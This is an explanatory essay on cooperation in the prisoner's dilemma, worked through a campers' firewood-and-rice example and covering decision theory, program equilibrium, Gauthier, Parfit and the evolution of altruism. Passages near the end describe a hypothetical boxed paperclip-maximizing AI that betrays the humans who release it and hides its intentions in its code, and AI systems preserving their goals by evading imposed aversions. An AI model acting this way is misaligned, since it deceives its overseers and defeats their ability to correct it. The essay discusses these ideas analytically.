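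The arithmetic analogy also supports less than he wanted. A causal decision theorist agrees that all rational players will choose alike, but thinks they will all defect. Comparing a world where everyone cooperates with one where everyone defects helps only if it is still an open question which choice is rational, and the dominance argument is supposed to have already shown that defection is.

Thinking about how others think can also undermine cooperation. In a game suggested by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everybody gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems like the obvious choice until a player wonders whether someone else might waver, realizes that the others must be wondering the same, and grows more worried. Hofstadter called this "reverberant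 doubt" and thought clever people were especially prone to it. But the doubt has to grow quite large before pushing makes sense. If each of the other nineteen independently has a 5% chance of pushing, there is a 38% chance that none does, so holding back is worth about $377 on average, compared with $100 for pushing.

### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

The philosopher David Lewis connected the dilemma to Newcomb's problem, which had already divided decision theorists. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, since people who do so usually find the million. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the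 choice can't change whether the million is there.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, imagined two prisoners who can each take or decline a thousand dollars. Each gets a million if and only if the other declines. He then removed the inessential parts of Newcomb's problem one at a time. The prediction needn't come before the choice, as long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on a process that could have been used to predict the choice. Watching a replica of the person face the same choice would be such a process, and even a poor replica has some predictive power. The most easily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. So each prisoner faces a Newcomb problem with the other prisoner in place of the predictor.

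The partner doesn't have to be a good replica. Let *r* be the small prize's value divided by the large prize's. EDT and CDT disagree whenever the process is right more than (1 + *r*)/2 of the time, averaged over the two choices. With prizes of a thousand and a million, that threshold is 50.05%. For the campers, the small prize is the 1 that Ana saves by keeping and the large prize is the 2 she gets from Ben's rice, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is 75%. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, because if Ben matches Ana's choice 75% of the time whichever she makes, *C* is 3/4 − 1/4, or 1/2. The essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* also gets 75%, for prison terms of zero to three years.

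Lewis himself thought it rational to defect however alike the prisoners were. He argued that his choice doesn't affect whether he gets the million, so taking the thousand leaves him a thousand dollars richer either way.

*Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* argues against Lewis with an example about vouchers. Carol pays $10 to anyone who chose a blue voucher and $1 to anyone else, plus $5 if the voucher is red. Blue brings in $10 and red $6, so both theories recommend blue. Dave offers the same terms, except that he pays the $10 to people whom the state of the universe a day earlier caused to choose blue. If the universe is deterministic, everyone gets what Carol would have paid them. Yet CDT now recommends red, because nobody can change yesterday's state and red adds $5 whatever that state was. A causal decision theorist can reply that Dave rewards people for the past they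 happen to have, and that everyone who picked blue passed up $5. The dispute has changed little since Lewis wrote, and both sides have committed supporters.

Some philosophers deny that the two problems are the same. José Luis Bermúdez, a critic listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that a prisoner who is sure both will choose alike no longer believes all four results are possible, and so isn't facing a prisoner's dilemma. This objection has force when the players are exact copies, but much less when a partner matches Ana's choice 80% of the time, since all four results remain possible and EDT still recommends that she give.

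### Adding up kindness, correlation and reciprocity

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, imagines two civilizations that glimpse each other once through a wormhole. Each sends one person to play. Cooperating gives the player a 1% chance of dying, and defecting gives the other player a 2% chance. The payoffs are the same as the campers', with percentage points of survival in place of dollars. He identifies three reasons to cooperate: kindness (*K*), correlation (*C*) and reciprocity (*R*). He proposes that someone who follows EDT should cooperate if *K* + *C* + *R* is more than 1/2.

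The first two terms follow from what each camper can expect.

| | Ana's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana gives** | −1 + 2*x* | 2 − *x* |
| **Ana keeps** | 2*y* | −*y* |

If Ana gives, her own expected payoff changes by 2*C* − 1 and Ben's by 2 − *C*. Weighting his by *K* and adding the two makes the advantage of giving

2*K* + 2*C* − *KC* − 1.

Without the term −*KC*, this is positive exactly when *K* + *C* is above 1/2. That term accounts for the 1 that Ben loses if he gives. If Ana's giving makes him more likely to give, it also makes that loss more likely, and she minds the loss in proportion to her kindness.

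| *K* | *C* | *K* + *C* | Full advantage of giving | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Gives |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.11 | Gives |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.52 | −0.026 | Keeps |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.24 | Keeps |

The simple rule gets only the third case wrong. It can go wrong only when the sum is between 0.5 and about 0.54, which hardly matters because any estimate of *C* will be rough.

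Suppose Ana thinks every proportion of campers who give in her situation is equally likely, and considers herself and Ben ordinary campers. Her own choice is her only evidence about his, so she puts the chance that he gives at 2/3 if she gives and 1/3 if she keeps her wood. *C* is therefore 1/3, which is too low for a selfish Ana to give but high enough for an Ana with a *K* of 1/4. If she has already watched a hundred other campers choose, her own choice is only one observation among 101, and *C* drops to about 0.01. The kinder Ana then keeps her wood as well.

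Christiano shares this worry. He finds *C* very hard to estimate. He thinks it is probably not zero but may well be extremely small, because much of the correlation disappears once a player has seen how other people behave. He expects *C* to be larger, perhaps much larger, for an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means acting on the policy it would have chosen before it had such information.

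He also describes a way in which a tiny *C* could matter. In a vast universe, a great many pairs may face the same dilemma, and Ana's giving is evidence that slightly more of the players give. The players whose choices go with hers lose by giving, and their partners gain twice as much. If she cares equally about everybody, she should therefore give however small *C* is. But if she cares three times as much about the people who choose as she does as about people in general, the losses outweigh the gains by three to two and she should keep. The argument is therefore much stronger for impartial people than for selfish ones. Christiano says that some of the quantities in it seem almost impossible to assess, and that there is a good chance his basic picture is completely wrong.

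Reciprocity only requires Ben to predict Ana's choice and act on his prediction, so unlike with correlation, he doesn't have to resemble her. Suppose he gives when he expects her to give, keeps when he expects her to keep, and is right 80% of the time in both cases. His chance of giving is then 80% if she gives and 20% if she keeps, so *R* is 0.6 and a selfish Ana gives. At 70% accuracy *R* is 0.4, and she also needs a little kindness or correlation to give. If there is only a 50% chance that Ben follows this policy, and he otherwise always keeps, 80% accuracy gives an *R* of only 0.3.

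Christiano compares this to a trade in which each side's offer depends on the other's, except that predictions replace conversation. He doubts that this alone gives people much reason to cooperate, because nobody can yet predict a stranger that well. He thinks it matters to a follower of CDT only if Ben predicts by simulating her in enough detail that she might be the simulation.

### Players who can read each other's code

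Prediction is easiest when the players are computer programs. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines an open-source game as one in which each player submits a program that receives the other player's program as input and chooses a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee independently found a program that can cooperate in a one-shot dilemma without risk. It gives if the other program's code is identical to its own and keeps otherwise. If both campers submit it, both get 1, and a camper who switches to anything else gets at most 0. But an extra space in one copy makes both programs keep. In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible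 cliques.

A more flexible program might run the other one to see what it does. But when two such programs meet, each has to run the other running itself, and neither finishes. LaVictoire and colleagues use proofs instead. Their FairBot gives if it can prove that the other program gives to it, and otherwise keeps.

Two FairBots will both give, even though each gives only if the other does. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Löb showed that when a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement that both FairBots give had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and give, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional from the FairBots' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both give, and both do. A real program can search only for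 proofs up to some length, but a version of the theorem still applies if the limit is high enough.

FairBot is also unexploitable: it never gives to a program that keeps against it. It does give to CooperateBot, a program that gives to everyone, which LaVictoire and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot gives only if it can also prove that the other program would keep against DefectBot, which never gives. CooperateBot would give to DefectBot, so PrudentBot keeps against CooperateBot. The table shows what each program earns with the campers' payoffs.

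| | Against its own copy | Against FairBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **PrudentBot** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to argue that it isn't wrong to exploit a program that cooperates with everyone. Someone with a cold can go out and spread the virus or stay at home. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. On paper this is a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to infect their friends in return. The example is persuasive because most people give no weight to a virus's welfare (their *K* for it is zero). It gives no reason to exploit a trusting camper who will miss his breakfast, but PrudentBot would treat him and the virus alike.

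None of this depends on EDT. The other program reads the camper's program, so the camper's choice affects what the other program does, and a causal decision theorist could submit FairBot too. But *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that mutual defection is still an equilibrium among readable programs. Much like repeated play, readable code makes cooperation possible for selfish players but doesn't guarantee it.

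### Cooperation based on similarity

Players can rarely read each other's code in full. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) shows that they can still cooperate if they see a single number indicating how differently their policies decide whether to cooperate. Each player submits a policy that cooperates when the number is at or below some threshold and defects when it is above.

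In the simplest example, the number is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both thresholds are 1, both players always give. Suppose Ana lowers hers to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so she gives only if the noise is at most 0.8, and keeps 20% of the time. Ben still has a threshold of 1 and keeps 10% of the time. On average, Ana saves 0.2 and loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so she gains nothing. If Ben's rice were worth 3 to her, she would lose 0.1 overall. Any secret lean towards defection makes her less similar to Ben, so he gives less often.

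Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with a suitable measure of difference, such signals can support much the same range of outcomes as endless repetition, including lopsided deals in which one camper gives far more often than the other. With more natural measures, in symmetrical games like the campers', for every equilibrium with unequal payoffs there is another that is better for one player and no worse for the other. Neural networks can learn to cooperate this way after suitable training against copies of themselves. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests whether similarity signals have the same effect on language models.

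But the signal has to be credible. Anyone can claim to reason as Ana does, and a selfish camper who fools her gets the firewood without giving anything in return.

### Partners who can't predict

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks people draw far too much comfort from these results. He disputes the belief that agents who follow logical decision theories will be friendly to one another and to us. Such an agent chooses as if it were settling the output of its reasoning wherever that reasoning occurs, including inside a copy or a predictor, so it cooperates with its copy. But Soares stresses that it does so only because it gets more of what it wants that way. The same agent defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it.

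He thinks the agent would spare the rock only if most of the players it expected to meet would punish it for not doing so, and he doubts that the real world contains enough such players.

Soares applies the point to a machine that wants only paperclips. Some humans have it locked in a box and are thinking of releasing it in return for half the universe. They can't really tell whether it will keep the bargain, but they put the chance at 50%, so releasing it seems to be worth a quarter of the universe on average. Soares argues that they will get nothing, because they would release a treacherous machine on the same hunch. The machine therefore loses nothing by being treacherous, and it ends up with twice as many paperclips. In Christiano's terms, *R* is zero because the humans' decision doesn't depend on what this particular machine would do. A capable machine might even hide its intentions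 in parts of its code that only a better predictor could follow, and so cooperate with that predictor while cheating the humans.

The argument is sound for an agent with no kindness, but it doesn't cover an agent with a little. A machine whose *K* was one in a thousand would still refuse to hand over half the universe, but it would give up something small whenever the humans gained more than a thousand times what it lost. Soares thinks it would be very hard to give a machine even this much kindness, and no decision theory would provide it.

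EDT, superrationality and readable code can all restore the cooperative act in a single round, even when *K* is zero. Suppose Ana, who is selfish and follows EDT, meets two campers with rice to spare. One thinks so much like her that *C* is 0.6, and he already has a stack of dry wood in his van. The other, Ben, needs her firewood to cook his breakfast, but his choices are unrelated to hers. Ana leaves her firewood for the first camper because his choice is correlated with hers, even though Ben needs it more.

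## Whether it pays to be a cooperative kind of agent

Suppose Ana and Ben meet in the afternoon and promise to exchange their goods. When Ana gets to the office that evening, Ben's rice is already on the shelf for her. She ends up 1 better off than she started if she takes the rice and leaves her firewood, and 2 better off if she takes the rice and keeps the wood. Ben has already acted and she knows what he did, so causal and evidential decision theory both recommend that a selfish Ana break her promise.

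In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gave this reasoning to a character called the Foole, who makes an agreement, lets the other party go first and then asks why he should do his part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), people who think like this cause trouble even for people who don't. If Ben merely suspects that Ana is a Foole, he expects to lose 1 by leaving the rice, so he keeps it, and they miss out on an exchange that would have helped them both.

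Hobbes answered the Foole that nobody will make agreements with a known promise-breaker. This is an argument from repeated play with a community rather than a single partner. Members might cooperate with anyone who has never cheated an innocent partner and defect against anyone who has. They can do this only if they know one another's records, which becomes harder as the community grows. Hobbes's argument also gives Ana no reason to keep her promise at a campsite where nobody else will ever hear what she did. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* compares two merchants who don't cheat, one because cheating would be unprofitable and the other because he is honest. Hobbes's answer could give the Foole the first merchant's reason not to cheat, but it could not make him honest.

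In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier asked what kind of agent it is best to be before asking which act is best, and he tried to show that it is rational to be a constrained maximizer. A straightforward maximizer always takes the act with the highest expected payoff to itself. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those it expects to cooperate, even when defecting would benefit it more, and defects against everyone else. McClennen (1988) points out in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* that both might play tit for tat in a repeated game, but only a constrained maximizer would still cooperate in a known last round, if it believed its partner was one too.

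Suppose the campers can see each other's dispositions perfectly, like programs that can read each other's code. Two constrained maximizers will then exchange their goods, while in any other pairing both campers will keep theirs.

| | Ben is constrained | Ben is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana is constrained** | +1, +1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana is straightforward** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Ana never does worse by being constrained, and she does better if Ben is constrained too. So although keeping dominates giving when she chooses an act, the cooperative disposition weakly dominates the selfish one when she chooses what kind of agent to be. She benefits because people like Ben will deal with her, even though she makes less from each deal than a successful cheat would.

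### How well people have to read each other

Gauthier called real people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) gives the condition he derived for constrained maximizing to be advantageous, which is simple with the campers' payoffs.

Let *r* be the share of campers who are constrained maximizers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability *p*, in which case both give. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for another constrained maximizer with probability *q*, in which case she gives and he keeps. In all other cases both keep.

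| | Payoff from meeting a constrained maximizer | Payoff from meeting a straightforward maximizer | Overall expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Constrained maximizer** | *p* | −*q* | *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* |
| **Straightforward maximizer** | 2*q* | 0 | 2*rq* |

Constrained maximizing pays more if *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* is greater than 2*rq*. Moving the terms in *q* to one side gives *rp* > (1 + *r*)*q*, and dividing by *rq* gives

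*p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

In the general game, with cost *c* and benefit *b*, the right-hand side is 1 + *c*/((*b* − *c*)*r*). The table shows the smallest ratio of *p* to *q* that satisfies the condition, first for the campers' usual payoffs and then for a wet night when each good is worth ten dollars to the other camper.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* needed when *b* = 2 | *p*/*q* needed when *b* = 10 |
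|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 12.1 |

Suppose constrained maximizers recognise each other 80% of the time and mistake a straightforward maximizer for one of their own 20% of the time. The ratio is 4, so constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones if they make up more than a third of the campers. When they make up half (*r* = 0.5), a constrained maximizer expects to gain 0.3 and a straightforward one 0.2. At *r* = 0.1, a constrained maximizer expects to lose 0.1, because most of the people she meets would take advantage of her, while a straightforward one expects to gain 0.04.

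If people read each other poorly, constrained maximizing may not benefit them, however common constrained maximizers are. With the campers' usual payoffs, two constrained maximizers must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by an impostor, even when nearly everyone is constrained. If they recognise each other half the time and impostors fool them a quarter of the time, a selfish camper should be a straightforward maximizer regardless of how many others are constrained. When constrained maximizers are rare, even those who are good judges of character may do worse than straightforward ones. If only one camper in a hundred is constrained, that camper has to be 101 times as likely to recognise another constrained maximizer as to fall for an impostor.

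Gauthier's calculation leaves out the case in which one constrained maximizer recognises another but is not recognised in return, so she gives and the other keeps. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) adds this accidental exploitation to the model. In the campers' game, this addition slightly helps Gauthier's case, because the one who gives loses 1 and the other gains 2. If each recognises the other 90% of the time, independently, both give in 81% of meetings and only one gives in 18%. Their average payoff is 0.81 + (0.18 × 0.5) = 0.9, whereas Gauthier's formula would give only 0.81.

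Franssen also argues, more damagingly, that the result holds only for a single person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats *r* as a fixed fact about the campsite, but if the other campers are also deciding what kind of agent to be, *r* depends on their decisions. When *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, a campsite where everyone is constrained is stable, because a lone straightforward maximizer would average 0.4 while the others average 0.8. But a campsite where everyone is straightforward is also stable, because the first constrained maximizer would lose 0.2 on average. Repeated play and readable code have the same limitation.

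*Translucent Players* (2014) models people who may detect one another's intentions, but it doesn't sort them into two kinds. Each player believes that if they changed their mind, the other might notice and respond. Suppose both campers intend to give, but if Ana changed her mind, Ben would notice with probability α and keep his rice. Changing her mind is then worth 2(1 − α) to her and giving is worth 1, so a selfish Ana gives if α is at least 1/2. In the general game the threshold is *c*/*b*, the same as for kindness, correlation and the chance of meeting again.

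Ana would do better still if she could seem constrained while being straightforward. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised this objection early on, and Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep up such a deception. Gauthier later gave up that claim and suggested that being able to promise sincerely has benefits of its own. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit asks how sincerity could benefit someone who can get away with insincerity. Peace of mind is one answer, but he doesn't think it is enough for Gauthier's purposes. His doubt fits the numbers, because once *q* is as high as *p*, Ana can't do better by being constrained.

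### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Suppose the condition holds and Ana has become a constrained maximizer. She is in the office with the rice in front of her. Gauthier needs to show that leaving the wood is now rational, even though it leaves her 1 worse off and gets her nothing more. He argues that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

Parfit rejects this step. He imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. One has a bomb and hopes to enslave the other by regularly threatening to set it off. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the second gives him a coconut. Since it was rational for the second man to become someone who ignores threats, Gauthier's original view implies that it is rational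 for him to keep the coconut, even though he will die.

Gauthier accepted this conclusion at first. He later required that the person still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit then supposes that ignoring threats had already saved the man's life once. The disposition has therefore been worth having overall, so on the revised view he should still die rather than give up a coconut, even if a rescue party has just landed.

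Gauthier could retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it makes one's life go better. That deals with the coconut, but it also releases Ana from her promise. Her trustworthiness helped her while Ben was deciding whether to leave the rice. Now that the rice is on the shelf, she would do better to lose the disposition briefly and take everything. The principle would bind her only if she were negotiating another agreement at that moment with somebody who could detect her disposition.

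Parfit takes another case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees him take it and realizes that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. While he is insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is also rational, since it results from an advantageous state of mind, even though it does nothing to deter the robber.

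Gauthier also argued that people are better off if they accept his view of rationality. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require wearing a pink bow tie, they would have a good reason to acquire the belief but no evidence for it.

Parfit's cases seem to me to defeat the general principle that acts inherit the rationality of the dispositions behind them.

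They weaken the case for having the disposition much less. He points out that under the ordinary theory of self-interest, people should also become trustworthy if that is the best policy, and that this theory differs from Gauthier's only in classing some of the resulting acts as irrational. The practical questions for Ana are whether she can drop the disposition once she has the rice, and whether Ben could have foreseen that.

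MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, identifies two things a constrained disposition could be. It might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a hypnotic compulsion, that makes Ana leave the wood whatever she wants at the time. Ben can then rely on her, but she isn't acting voluntarily or rationally. Or it might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference, which matters more to her than the 1 she could gain by cheating. She then cooperates voluntarily and rationally, but nothing is constraining her. She is a straightforward maximizer with different aims, and her payoffs are no longer those of a prisoner's dilemma.

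MacIntosh prefers the second interpretation. In *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1991), he argues that someone about to face the dilemma has a selfish reason to replace their preferences. He proposes a preference for cooperating with people who have the same preference and for defecting against everyone else, including people who cooperate unconditionally. If Ana instead came to prefer giving no matter what Ben did, he could exploit her. If she merely came to like mutual giving best, she still wouldn't give when the choices were secret, because she would have no assurance that Ben would.

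So the preference that benefits its holder most is quite different from kindness. If Ana adopted it, she would take the rice of a camper who gives to everyone, as the program PrudentBot would. She would reliably and willingly cooperate with her own kind, but she need not care whether Ben has breakfast.

McClennen defends cooperation with a different account of what happens in the office. A resolute chooser makes a plan and then lets it shape what she prefers to do when it is time to act. If Ana compares the results in isolation, she would still rather have both the rice and the wood, but given her agreement with Ben, she prefers to leave the wood. She never acts against her preferences among the available acts, so McClennen finds it somewhat misleading to call her constrained. He thinks preferences that vary with context can be useful and hence rational. He also thinks rational people who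 know each other to be rational owe it to themselves to cooperate.

This gives Ana a way to keep her promise without a compulsion or a drug. But "useful and hence rational" is close to the inference that Parfit attacks, and a Foole will ask why her preference for carrying out the plan should outlast its usefulness. McClennen can reply that if a person reopens every plan at the last moment, nobody who can read her disposition will make plans with her. That is a good reason to become resolute, but a critic will say it is a reason to have the disposition, not to perform the act.

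In *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, Sugden compares Gauthier's view to team reasoning, in which people ask "What should we do?" before working out their own parts. He gives the example of two footballers who can each move left or right. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both go left, 11% if both go right, and none otherwise. Both going right is better, but a player who asks only what he should do, given what he expects his teammate to do, has no decisive reason to go right. He should do so if his teammate will, but his teammate is in the same position. Both players want the same thing, so the problem isn't due to selfishness.

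If Ana and Ben reason as a team, they will choose the exchange and each do their part. Sugden thinks this can coherently be called rational in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that the payoffs describe what the players would choose when acting alone and don't determine by definition what they will do together. The footballers have no temptation to resist once they have agreed on right, but Ana does, and seeing the rice will lead a Foole who can still ask "What should I do?" to ask it again.

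Orthodox reasoners may even do better than people who accept Gauthier's theory. In *Constraint Games and the Orthodox Theory of Rationality*, Barnes (1997) distinguishes disposition games, in which the payoff depends on a judgement of someone's present disposition, from behaviour games, in which it depends on a prediction of what they will do. He classes the prisoner's dilemma as a disposition game and Newcomb's problem as a behaviour game. He argues that people who accept a theory like Gauthier's do marginally better in behaviour games, but that orthodox agents do significantly better in disposition games. Orthodox agents can cultivate a habit of keeping promises, which they regard as a useful weakness, and still profit when they manage to overcome it.

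If Ben can tell only that Ana sincerely means to leave the wood, she may change her mind later without having deceived him at the time. Temporary sincerity won't help her, though, if he can predict what she will do when she sees the rice. According to the 2021 encyclopedia entry, proposals to revise the theory of rational choice, like Gauthier's and McClennen's, have been the least influential of the main replies to the Foole.

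### Emotions as commitments

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as guilt and anger can commit people to acts that don't serve their immediate interests. People feel guilt at the moment of temptation, whereas the benefits of a good reputation come later. If Ana would feel bad enough about cheating Ben to outweigh the extra 1, she will leave the wood even if nobody would find out.

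The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example that doesn't rely on Frank's theory. Suppose that breaking a promise to someone who has kept theirs costs Ana γ in guilt. Keeping the wood is then worth 2 − γ and leaving it is worth 1, so she leaves it, as promised, if γ is above 1. If Ben knows that γ is above 1, he can safely go first, even if he would feel no guilt himself. Ana's guilt needn't make her easy to exploit, because she can keep her wood without guilt if Ben breaks the agreement first.

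But Ben has to know, and Frank thought that people often can tell, because emotions show in the face and voice in ways that are hard to control. Most people can't blush at will, or stop themselves from blushing. Someone with no conscience may imitate the signs of one, but the imitation is usually less convincing than the real thing. In terms of Gauthier's condition, such emotions raise *p* more than *q*. Frank still expected populations to contain both honest people and cheats, because checking people's sincerity takes effort. Where nearly everyone is honest, few will bother, so a cheat can prosper. Where cheats are common, checking becomes worth the effort again.

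In a passage quoted by MacIntosh, Gauthier explains that he left feelings out of his main argument because he didn't want his case against straightforward maximization to depend on assuming that people are emotionally unsuited to it. But he expected societies to cultivate guilt in support of cooperation. Frank's account depends on such feelings, and it also eases MacIntosh's dilemma. Ana doesn't choose to feel guilty, so Ben can rely on her guilt, but the feeling changes what she wants, so she still leaves the wood willingly.

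Guilt is also closer to care than a preference for trading with similar people is, because Ana feels guilty about having wronged Ben. Her guilt works as a commitment only if she can't switch it off when the rice is on the shelf. If she could switch it off, whether she would want to depends on whether her values would survive her own reflection.

### The evolution of concern for others

If natural selection can favour a conscience, nobody has to choose one for selfish reasons. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) models a population whose members all reason correctly about how to get what they want but can inherit different wants. Each puts a weight δ on the other player's payoff and 1 − δ on their own, so the kindness weight *K* is δ/(1 − δ). They play a Nash equilibrium of the game with these weighted payoffs, but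 they reproduce according to the original payoffs, so caring about others brings no direct reproductive benefit.

The simulations start with 10,000 entirely selfish individuals, and δ occasionally mutates at random. In one set of prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 5, a lone cooperator gets 0 and two defectors get 1 each. If two cooperators get less than 4 each, selfishness persists. If they get between 4 and 5, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but less selfish individuals invade and cooperation evolves.

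They succeed because others may not cooperate with a selfish individual. With suitable payoffs, people who care moderately about others cooperate with partners who will cooperate and defect against partners who won't. These conditional cooperators exist only if the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to more than those for a lone defector and a lone cooperator. In the campers' game the two sums are equal (1 + 0 = 2 − 1), as they are in the general game for any *b* and *c*. A camper with a fixed *K* therefore gives either to everyone or to no one, and in this model the selfish campers win.

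A small change to the campsite example can allow for conditional cooperators. If the office gives each camper an extra 50 cents when both leave something, mutual giving is worth 1.5 each. A camper with a *K* between 1/5 and 1/2 then prefers to give if the other gives and to keep otherwise. With a *K* of 0.3, for example, she values mutual giving at 1.95 and cheating a giver at 1.7, but she values giving to a cheat at −0.4 and keeping when the other keeps at 0. She therefore gives nothing to a selfish partner, while a kinder partner who also gives gets 1.5.

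Cooperators don't permanently take over in such dilemmas. Conditional cooperators sometimes fail to cooperate with each other, so once selfish individuals are rare, unconditional cooperators do better and spread. Selfish individuals then return by exploiting them. Conditional cooperators recover because they withhold cooperation from the selfish, and the cycle starts again. The older encyclopedia entry reports a related finding by the philosopher Brian Skyrms and others that something like constrained maximization can evolve under suitable conditions.

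Salahshour and Couzin assume that everyone knows exactly how altruistic their partner is. They think this may be reasonable in small groups or where people have reputations, but acknowledge that people are often uncertain about each other's motives. Their result depends mostly on this assumption. If the campers can't tell who is kind and meet at random, kind and selfish campers are equally likely to receive a gift, but the kind ones give up 1 more each time, so the selfish ones always do better.

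With perfect information, who meets whom matters much less. Salahshour and Couzin get similar results whether they pair individuals at random or place them on a grid to play with their neighbours. But if people can't tell who is kind, kindness can spread only if kind people meet each other more often than chance would predict. Suppose a kind camper always gives, a selfish one always keeps, and a kind camper's chance of meeting another kind one is higher than a selfish camper's by *a*. A kind camper loses 1 by giving but receives 2*a* more on average than a selfish one, so kindness spreads if *a* is above 1/2. In general, *a* must be above *c*/*b*, where *c* is the giver's loss and *b* is the recipient's gain.

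Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, after W. D. Hamilton, who derived it for altruism between relatives, with genetic relatedness in place of *a*. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, which just meets the threshold for exchanging firewood and rice. On the wet night, the threshold falls to 1/10, so first cousins, at 1/8, would exceed it.

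## Whether a kind agent would keep its kindness after reflection

Ana and another camper, Mira, have left firewood at the office every night this summer. Ana does it because she cares about the people who collect it, and her kindness weight *K* is 0.8. Mira's is 0, and she gives only because she expects to meet the same people again and wants them to keep giving to her. The office's records look the same for both women. Over the winter, each reads some game theory and thinks hard about her conduct.

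### Cooperation that depends on a payoff

Mira's reasons to cooperate all depend on repeated meetings, prediction or reputation. Once she understands this, she can look for nights when none of them applies. On the last night of the season, for instance, Ben's rice is already on the shelf and he is moving abroad in the morning. Mira gains 1 by keeping her wood and loses nothing she cares about.

If such nights are rare, her behaviour will hardly change; she might make an exception one time in a hundred. But she will make those exceptions when other people cannot protect themselves from her, and the better she reasons, the more exceptions she will find.

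Giving Mira a rule wouldn't help much. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) discusses making a machine feel revulsion at rewriting its own code. He expected a capable machine to treat the revulsion as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine to do the work. Mira could get around a queasy feeling about cheating in much the same way, by sending a friend to collect the rice.

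Ana can find the same night and see that giving will bring her nothing in return. But her *K* is above the threshold of 1/2, so she still prefers to give, whether or not Ben ever learns who left the wood. She wasn't relying on the strategic case for cooperating, so a gap in it doesn't affect her. She would stop only if reflection gave her a reason to change *K*.

### Judging a change by present values

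Suppose Ana could take a pill that would permanently set her *K* to 0. She has to decide while she still cares about strangers. If she keeps her kindness and cooperates, each future game is worth −1 + 1.6 = 0.6 by her present values. If she takes the pill, she will defect, which is worth 0. If the other camper gives, both figures rise by 1.2. Over a hundred games, the pill would leave her 60 worse off by her present values. She knows she wouldn't regret it afterwards, but she now wants people to have breakfast, and fewer of them would if she took the pill.

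Omohundro argued that nearly all capable machines will want to preserve their goals. A machine that loves books, for example, has a strong reason to guard against being talked into wanting to burn them, because it would then spend its future destroying what it now values.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a formal version of this argument and shows where the argument fails. At each step in the paper's model, an agent chooses both an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. Whether it keeps its values depends on how it evaluates the future. The table applies the paper's three kinds of agent to Ana's pill, for a night when she is sure Ben will give.

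| Kind of agent | How Ana evaluates tomorrow | Value of staying kind | Value of taking the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
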